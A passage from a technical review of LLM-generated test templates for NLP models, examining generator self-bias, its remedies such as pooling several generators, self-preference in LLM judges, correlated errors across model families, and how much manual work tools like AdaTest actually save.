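They report that wrong labels account for 67% of self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These are shares of the sum of the three parts, which exceeds the directly measured self-bias by 33% and 19%. The label effect alone is 89% and 95% of the direct measurement. The parts evidently overlap or behave differently when combined, so the exact percentages are not very informative, but labels are clearly the largest source in both tasks.

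The topic figures are the least certain. Measuring them called for people to reword and label the generated questions, which was impractical, so the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini for both tasks. Its mistakes may resemble those of some tested models, particularly the two from OpenAI, in which case the topic figures would partly reflect a label effect. The label figures don't have this problem because the researchers compared each model's labels with the original human ones.

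### Pooling several generators

*Silencer* also proposes four remedies, all of which need several generators:

1. Shared attributes. Each generator lists attributes to vary, as in AttrPrompt, and then works from a merged version of all the lists.
2. Cross-paraphrasing. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning.
3. Label calibration. The original generator sees every generator's answer and reasoning, then chooses the label again.
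4. Weighted ensemble. The final test combines questions from all the generators and takes more from those whose results agree with the combined results.

The weights in the last step start out equal. The program calculates each model's average score over all the tests and correlates those averages with the scores on each generator's test. A test with a higher correlation gets more weight, and the program repeats the calculation with the new weights until they settle. This method needs no human-written benchmark, but it depends on most of the generators being reasonably sound, because it would count a mistake they share as agreement.

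Together, the remedies reduced self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 on average over three tasks and two methods of generating questions. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The next table shows how self-bias changed at each stage for tests written with BenchMaker.

| Version of the test | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
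| Original | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Shared attributes only | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Label calibration only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, pooled by weight | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Most of the improvement came from pooling. Label calibration helped less than the size of the label effect would suggest, probably because it corrected few labels. In a check that again used o3-mini as the judge, calibration raised label accuracy only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and it made Gemini's labels slightly worse.

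Self-bias can average near zero even when some generators gain from it and others lose. The pooled test's higher correlation with human tests is better evidence that it is more accurate, though part of the increase may come from averaging out the peculiarities of individual tests.

Three generators give most of the benefit. When generators were weighted equally, self-bias was 0.031 with three and 0.008 with seven. Weighting made almost no difference with three, because there were too few results to estimate the weights well. A tester with three generators could therefore skip the weighting and take the same number of templates from each. The full method uses about 30% more tokens, which is a small increase for a template suite.

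### Writing the test and scoring it

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied translation, where many answers can be right and someone has to score them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per translation direction. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote it scored the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the scores into ranks, with 1 the best and ties allowed. The table gives average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo.

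| Translator | Test by Gemini | Test by GPT | Test by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked first on the test it wrote. Xu and colleagues measure self-bias as the gap between a model's rank on its own test and its average rank on the other two. By this measure, Gemini gained 0.26 places, GPT 0.29 and Claude 0.55.

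This comparison treats the rankings from the other two models' tests as correct, which probably exaggerates the self-bias. Those tests also favour the models that wrote them, which pushes the other models down. Suppose there are n equally good models, each gains g places on its own test, and there are no ties. Each model then loses an average of g/(n − 1) places on the other models' tests, so its measured self-bias is g × n/(n − 1). With three models, that is 1.5 times the real gain.

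To separate writing from scoring, Xu and colleagues had an independent translation metric score the translations of generated texts. They also had the models score translations of texts written by people.

| Places gained | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts only | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Model scores the translations only | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Model does both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

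They conclude that the two biases compound. Their results do show more bias from writing and scoring together than from writing alone. But for Gemini and GPT, scoring alone produced more bias than doing both, and only for Claude was the combined bias larger than the sum of the two separate biases. The scoring-only texts were different, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, and we can't tell from this experiment how the two effects combine. The first row, writing alone, is the most relevant to template tests with fixed labels, and it has the smallest gains for all three models.

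Several 2026 studies looked at scoring separately. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help, since two commercial judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) showed no less self-preference when they reasoned more.

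However, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models strongly preferred model-written text but had no detectable extra preference for their own. It also cites an experiment in which rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half, so some apparent self-preference is probably a preference for a style. Keeping a model from judging its own answers may not be enough to prevent bias, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies in which judges favoured other models from their own family.

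### Repetitive texts and weak languages

Xu and colleagues trace the writing bias to repetitive text. Each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara were more similar to one another than to the other models' texts, even on different topics. Short sequences recurred at least ten times in 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts repeated a single word dozens of times, and Gemini translated all the repetitions together as "various other activities".

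Gemini was slightly better than the other models at removing repetition when it translated its own repetitive texts. In Aymara, 90.4% of its translations of these texts were still repetitive, compared with 94.2% for each of the other two models. This difference is too small to explain much. Claude wrote no repetitive texts, but it had the largest self-bias when it also did the scoring.

The language the models wrote in mattered more. No model gained more than 0.15 places when they wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, but the gains ranged from 0.20 to 0.62 when they wrote in Bemba and translated into English. The researchers found a similar pattern with open-ended chat prompts. They describe the bias as near zero in English and Korean, which is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT gained about 0.2 places in English, Korean and Bemba alike.

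The writing bias is therefore probably small for a test suite in English, but it is likely to be larger in a language that the generator writes poorly.

Choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias somewhat. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues kept the 50 least similar to the rest and compared them with a random 50. With the independent metric, Gemini's gain fell from 0.21 to 0.17 places, GPT's fell from 0.24 to 0.20, and Claude's disappeared. Their table shows that variety reduced Claude's bias the most, although they write that it helped Claude less than the others. When the models also scored the translations, only Gemini's bias fell noticeably.

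The wording of the request can also matter. When Xu and colleagues asked models for a text together with its reference translation, the texts were easier to translate than when they asked for the text alone. Scores for translations of Gemini's Bemba texts improved from 8.49 to 2.73 (lower is better), though scores for GPT's and Claude's changed little. A model that has to supply the answer may avoid cases it finds difficult. A tester can guard against this by asking for the templates first and deciding the labels in a separate step.

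### Large models on human and generated templates

Of these experiments, only AutoTestForge's uses templates. After testing small classifiers, Xing and colleagues ran their suites on four large language models. Human-designed templates exposed more errors than generated ones. The researchers suggest that this is because generated templates follow the statistical patterns that language models have learned, while people write less predictable sentences. The table gives failure rates on the fully processed suites, for templates written entirely by people and entirely by a model.

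| Tested model | Sentiment, human | Sentiment, generated | Similarity, human | Similarity, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.45% | 14.29% | 28.31% | 40.79% |
| GPT-4o | 37.38% | 24.61% | 19.05% | 34.11% |
| Llama 3 70B | 31.50% | 13.30% | 33.28% | 37.92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.00% | 29.63% | 57.23% | 40.86% |
| Average | 35.33% | 20.46% | 34.47% | 38.42% |

The sentiment results agree with their conclusion, since all four models failed human templates more often. On sentence similarity, three of the four failed generated templates more often. The paper supports its general claim by citing failure rates of 42.00% and 57.23% on human templates, but both belong to Llama 3 8B, the one model that fits the claim in both tasks. (The similarity averages printed in the paper, 26.88% and 37.61%, leave that model out. The averages above include it.)

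The sentiment gap is also hard to interpret. Before AutoTestForge processed the templates, the average failure rates were close, at 10.17% for human templates and 7.83% for generated ones. GPT-4o failed 2.16% of the unprocessed human cases but 37.38% of the processed ones. A model that good is unlikely to misclassify over a third of short opinions, so many of these failures probably come from damaged sentences or from wrong labels that AutoTestForge's final vote keeps.

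The prompt may have added a few errors, because one sentence in it specifies "positive-1" or "neutral-0" and another specifies "negative-0" or "positive-1".

This experiment can't measure self-bias in any case. Xing and colleagues don't specify which of their three generators wrote the templates for these results. If it was Llama 3 70B, that model was tested on templates it wrote. GPT-3.5 was tested on a suite it had helped write, because it rewrote the cases that most voters rejected.

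The paper would have needed to report every tested model's results on each generator's templates to check for self-bias. Until someone does this, its advice to use generated templates for routine testing and human-written ones for critical checks rests mainly on the sentiment results.

### Relatives of the generator

Models from the same company often share training data or are built on one another, so they may make the same mistakes as a test generator from that company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%.

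Other things being equal, agreement was 2 percentage points higher on the first leaderboard and 7 points higher on the second when both models came from the same company. Two more closely related Llama models, one apparently the other with vision added, gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. But accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies, so using a generator from another company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

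Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the labels for testing the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the labeller, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. A weak generator that writes its own labels can therefore make a better model look worse than it is.

The overlap between two models' errors varies widely from pair to pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined four pairs of models on hard science questions. When at least one model in a pair answered incorrectly, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1% and 46.5% of the time, depending on the pair. It's therefore worth measuring the overlap for the specific models being used.

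Studies from 2026 that tested model families on their own generated questions mostly found small average effects. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had eight models write computer science questions in English and compared each family's accuracy on its own questions with its accuracy on the other families' questions. GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on their own questions, and four other families scored between 0.7 and 1.8 points higher. Grok showed no real difference, Qwen scored 3.1 points lower, and Claude scored 9.1 points lower.

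These gaps mix self-bias with difficulty, as Zheng and colleagues point out. A fairer comparison looks at how far a family is above or below the average on its own questions, and subtracts the same figure for other questions. Claude scored 79.0% on its own questions, where the average was 85.7%, and 88.1% on the others, where the average was about 88.7%. That leaves a disadvantage of about 6 points instead of 9. The same correction turns Qwen's disadvantage into an advantage of about 1 point. (The published averages cover only questions with automatically checkable answers, so these corrections are rough.)

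*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compares the accuracy of the model family that wrote a test with that of other families on the same test, subtracting the others' accuracy from the writer's. The differences were −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini and 2.00 for Claude. Subtracting removes the effect of test difficulty but not of model ability, since a strong family would score higher than the others no matter which family wrote the test.

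A small average effect can hide large effects on individual models. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that use online tools, models did only 0.5 points better on average on tasks written by their own family. But GPT-5.4 mini did 28.2 points better and GLM-5.1 25.5 points better, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M3 did about 19 points worse. GLM-5.1 ranked second with 50.3%, but on tasks from other families it scored 46.4%, level with the third-place model.

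*DevBench* (2026), a test of code completion, is the best evidence that self-bias can be kept small. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 candidate tasks from the same prompts. The effect of sharing a family with the generator was small and not statistically significant after controlling for the tested model, generator, programming language, task type and answer length. The three sets of tasks also ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.91.

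Those tasks came with code that checked each answer by running it, and two people reviewed every task. This removed most chances for a generator to benefit from its own wrong labels. The result fits *Silencer*'s finding that labels are the main source of self-bias, although code tasks differ from sentiment templates in many other ways.

Helping to build a test can also lower a model's score. *M-GATE* (2026) selected grammar questions that some models on a five-model panel had answered wrongly, then tested models from the same five families. If models in the same family tend to fail on the same questions, this selection lowers the tested models' scores as well as the panel's. To check for this effect, the researchers recalculated each family's scores using only questions that would have qualified without that family's vote. They advise readers to allow for this selection bias in the published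 grammar scores. The same problem applies to the models that vote in AutoTestForge.

### Testing a generator fairly

The simplest solution is to leave the generator and closely related models out of the ranking. Xu and colleagues found that this works when the generator is much stronger than the models it tests. Gemini, GPT and Claude all ranked three open models, Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3, in the same order on Bemba texts.

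If a model that generated templates must also be tested, the tester should collect templates from at least three model families and report a separate failure rate for each combination of generator and tested model. The tester can then compare two models using only templates from families other than theirs. Ranking models after removing each one's own templates is less reliable, because each model is scored on a slightly different test.

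Another option is to generate the tests with a model older than those being tested. *DevBench* used models from 2024 to write tasks for models from 2025 and 2026, so no model took a test it had written. The older model's labels will need more checking, because the tested models may be better at the task than it was.

A second model that checks the labels should come from a different family. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), review by the same kind of model raised the accuracy of a Qwen model's judgements from 66.5% to 74.0% on questions that cited a misleading authority. Review by GPT-4o worked better on three of the four kinds of misleading cue. Agreement between families still doesn't prove that a label is correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and the Claude models all got six of 46 hard science questions wrong.

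Small suites will usually miss moderate self-bias. With 36 templates per generator, as in AutoTestForge, and a correlation of 0.5 between fillings of the same template, each set provides as much information as at most 72 independent cases. A failure rate of 20% would then have a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points. An advantage of 5 points would usually go unnoticed, so a non-significant difference doesn't show that there is no bias.

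Checking the labels directly is more reliable, and a tester comparing two models on a two-label task only needs to check the cases where the models disagree. When they give the same answer, both are marked right or both are marked wrong, whatever the label, so the difference between their scores doesn't change.

In the example at the start of this section, the generator and its rival disagree on about 240 of the 1,000 cases if their errors are otherwise independent. The tester reads those 240 without seeing the labels or knowing which model gave which answer, and finds that about 82 are mislabelled. Correcting those labels turns the generator's 7.2-point lead into a 7.2-point deficit, which is the true difference between the models.

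## Counting the manual work saved

A generator saves people the time of writing templates, but they spend some of that time checking its output. Most published estimates of the saving are given in templates or failures rather than hours, so a tester first needs to know how long the work takes by hand.

### Writing templates by hand

The usual figure for writing templates by hand is five to seven an hour. It comes from *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* (Bhatt, Jain and colleagues, 2021), which used CheckList to test an in-house system that detects offensive content. Five annotators with roughly graduate-level knowledge of NLP each wrote a set of templates, following a written guide to what the system should catch. An hour's work covered one or two capabilities.

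The annotators took between half a working day and two full days, or 4 to 16 hours, to write each set of 18 to 25 templates. The hourly figure understates this, since it implies two and a half to five hours per set. In interviews, they said it was hard to come up with the vocabulary and to know which templates were good without seeing the model's answers.

One annotator may not be enough, either. The same model failed 20% of one annotator's test cases and 38% of another's. Part of the gap may come from differences in which capabilities they tested, since at least one annotator skipped a category.

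### What CheckList's users gained

Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with NLP experience two hours, including instructions, to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions, and measured what they produced. Six people had no help, six had CheckList's list of capabilities, and six had the list plus templates and suggested words. In the table, a test is a group of cases for one behaviour, and a bug is a test whose failures the participant rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity.

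| Average per person | No help | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The paper's headline result, more than twice as many tests and almost three times as many bugs, compares the first and last columns. Participants found 3.3 of the 4.0 extra bugs with only a short list of things to test, which anyone can reuse without a language model. Templates multiplied the cases per test by 40 but helped participants find only 0.7 more bugs, which is less than the variation between participants.

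Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The team thought of about 30 tests and, with the researchers' help, had time to build about 20. They found many new bugs, although the service had already been through many rounds of testing and fixes. A generator might have helped them build the rest.

### Savings counted in templates

Yang and colleagues report that TestAug saves at least 98.0% of the manual effort. For sentiment, they began with 29 templates and their system produced 1,441 more, so the new ones make up

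1,441 / (1,441 + 29) = 98.0%

of the total. This would be the share of effort saved only if people would otherwise have written all 1,441. That is unlikely, because the suite covers just 11 sentiment behaviours. If the system had produced twice as many templates, the "saving" would have risen to 99% without anyone working a minute less.

The figure also leaves out the hand-labelling for TestAug's 15 filters, each of which needed at least 100 valid and 100 invalid cases. If 87% of the output is valid, someone has to read about 790 cases to find 100 invalid ones. At the validity rates in the paper, the 15 filters would need about 6,800 judgements. At 20 seconds each, that is 38 hours, long enough to write 190 to 270 templates by hand at five to seven an hour. The filters can go on checking new cases for the same tests, so the labelling might be worthwhile for a very large suite, but a tester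 who wants 30 templates would never save that much time.

Xing and colleagues compare AutoTestForge with the hourly figure from Bhatt and colleagues and say that it does the job in minutes or less, but they report no timings. The claim is plausible for writing the templates, since a few requests can return all 36. But some of the time saved comes from omitting a human check. Someone cross-checked the handwritten sets in the earlier study, whereas AutoTestForge leaves the checking to classifiers, whose final vote can keep wrong labels.

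### A timed comparison

K, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual CheckList*, timed six software developers, all native speakers of Hindi, as they made Hindi templates for sentiment and natural language inference. Two wrote templates from scratch, two translated English templates, and two corrected machine-made templates. The machine-made templates came from Bing Translator and a program that worked out the slots, not from an LLM, but correcting an LLM's templates is a similar job.

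| Method | Sentiment: minutes per template | Sentiment: templates | Inference: minutes per template | Inference: templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 5.38 | 17 | 4.69 | 16 |
| Translating | 2.07 | 44.5 | 3.67 | 22.5 |
| Correcting | 1.77 | 86 | 1.91 | 51.5 |

The developers had to heavily edit or remove about a third of the machine-generated templates. In one error, "the service is poor" became a Hindi sentence meaning that the service was short of money. Even so, correcting a template took 59–67% less time than writing one from scratch.

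Correcting the machine's templates took less time per template than translating by hand, but more time in total. Multiplying the times by the numbers of templates gives about 150 minutes for correcting the sentiment templates and about 90 minutes for translating them. Both pairs of people started from the same 32 English templates, but the correctors ended up with more, partly because Hindi grammar often needs several versions of one English pattern. With two people per method, individual speed could also explain some of the difference. Still, when a generator produces three times as many templates, correcting the extra ones can use up the time saved on each.

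### Accepting and rejecting suggestions

Ribeiro and Lundberg keep a person involved throughout. In their system, AdaTest, a language model proposes tests and the tester accepts or ignores them:

1. The tester opens a topic, such as negated praise, that contains a few example tests.
2. The program puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3. It favours tests that the model fails or nearly fails, and tends to put these last, where they influence GPT-3 most.
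3. GPT-3 writes new tests, typically 25 to 150 for each prompt. The program runs them on the tested model and sorts them so that the likeliest failures come first.
4. The tester reads the top few, accepts the valid ones and can sort them into subtopics.
5. The accepted tests become examples for the next round.

One user started with "This is not good", which the sentiment model correctly gave no chance of being positive. A few rounds later, the user had reached "I didn't think the pizza was any good", which the model scored as 28% likely to be positive, and eventually "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which it scored at 94%.

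The tester also has to remove wrong labels. GPT-3 proposed "I am tired of being silenced" as a sentence that should not count as negative, and the tester ignored the suggestion. AdaTest produces single sentences, so a tester who wants templates has to add the slots afterwards.

Ribeiro and Lundberg first tried AdaTest on ten people with a background in machine learning and NLP. The participants tested Microsoft's sentiment service and the text completions of GPT-2, an older language model. Each did eight tasks of eight minutes, half with AdaTest and half with CheckList, starting from four tests that the model passed. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Someone found fewer with AdaTest in only one case, by a single test.

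The second study had 24 participants with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective, a tool for moderating online comments, would class as toxic. For each topic, they spent five minutes typing sentences into an interface that showed the model's prediction as they wrote, then ten minutes using AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Practice may have helped, since AdaTest always came second, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it explains a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold gain.

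Both studies counted failing sentences, not separate faults. The researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates, but AdaTest is designed to find variations on a failure, so the number of faults probably rose by less than five or ten times. Removing near-duplicates may also have put CheckList at a disadvantage, because sentences made from one template are nearly all alike. However, AdaTest did help a bilingual speaker search more widely for gender errors in a translation system. Working alone, this person found 4 errors using 15 different subjects, such as "my mom", and with AdaTest they found 32 errors using 30 subjects.

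Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, added a box to AdaTest where users can ask GPT-3 for the tests they want. Six industry practitioners used the new version for 30 minutes each and found about 0.8 failures a minute. The researchers report rates of 0.2–0.5 for CheckList and 0.6–2 for AdaTest in earlier studies, but those participants had narrower tasks. GPT-3 wrote 80% of the failing tests for a sentiment model and 64% of those for a question-answering system.

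One of the ready-made requests is to fill in a template whose slot contains an instruction, such as "The employee gives their best effort but {insert slightly negative attribute of employee}." It produced nearly a third of the failures in question answering but none in sentiment, so its usefulness seems to depend heavily on the task.

Newer models should make better suggestions than GPT-3, and testers say that using LLMs saves time. In interviews for *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (2025), nine of 15 practitioners mentioned saving time, though only two mentioned less effort in creating tests. They were giving their impressions of ordinary software testing, and nobody timed their work.

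### A budget for 30 templates

These figures are enough for a rough budget. The table uses a manual writing rate of five to seven templates an hour and the correction times from K and colleagues. The ten minutes for generation, 20 seconds per audited case and one minute per failure are assumptions.

| Job | By hand | With a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 30 templates | 4 h 20 min to 6 h | 10 min |
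| Correcting the templates | – | 55 min |
| Auditing 300 cases | 1 h 40 min | 1 h 40 min |
| Reading 100 failures | 1 h 40 min | 1 h 40 min |
| Total | 7 h 40 min to 9 h 20 min | 4 h 25 min |

The generator cuts the tester's time by 42–53%, far less than 98%. If the tester trusts the handwritten templates enough to skip auditing them, the saving falls to 26–42%. An audit that measures label noise to within half a percentage point can take about 4,500 cases, or 25 hours. If both suites get that audit, the generator saves only 10–15%.

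Using a generator saves a larger share of the work for larger suites, because the audit doesn't have to grow with the number of templates. Writing 300 templates by hand would take 43 to 60 hours and correcting 300 generated ones about nine, so the overall saving would be roughly 70–80%. This is probably the best reason to use a generator, since a suite with many templates gives much stronger evidence than one that fills a few templates many times.

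### The work that remains

The budget leaves out the work of deciding what to test. A language model can suggest behaviours, but people who know the product and its users will think of different ones. The six practitioners in the study by Rastogi and colleagues created 27 topics, and only two overlapped. The choice of testers also matters. When participants in Ribeiro and Lundberg's second study wrote statements for the opposite political side, people from that side were only half as likely to say they might post them. A language model writing on behalf of a group may well have the same problem.

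Someone also has to settle ambiguous labels. Participants using the 2023 version of AdaTest marked the result "Not sure" for about 3% of the sentiment tests and 13% of the question-answering tests. One doubtful sentence was "She is a single mother who is working to support her children," which the model had classed as positive. Whether that is a failure depends on what the product is for, so the decision belongs to whoever is responsible for it. Bhatt and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about what was offensive even with detailed guidelines, so each decision is worth writing down for the next tester.

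Finally, someone has to read the failures and work out what they have in common, as Zhao and colleagues did for SynthEval. One researcher trying an early version of the 2023 tool saw a model classify "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that the cheerful first half was misleading it. Another drew a similar conclusion from "They give their best effort, but they are always late." A guess like this is easy to turn into a template, with one slot for the good news and another for the complaint.
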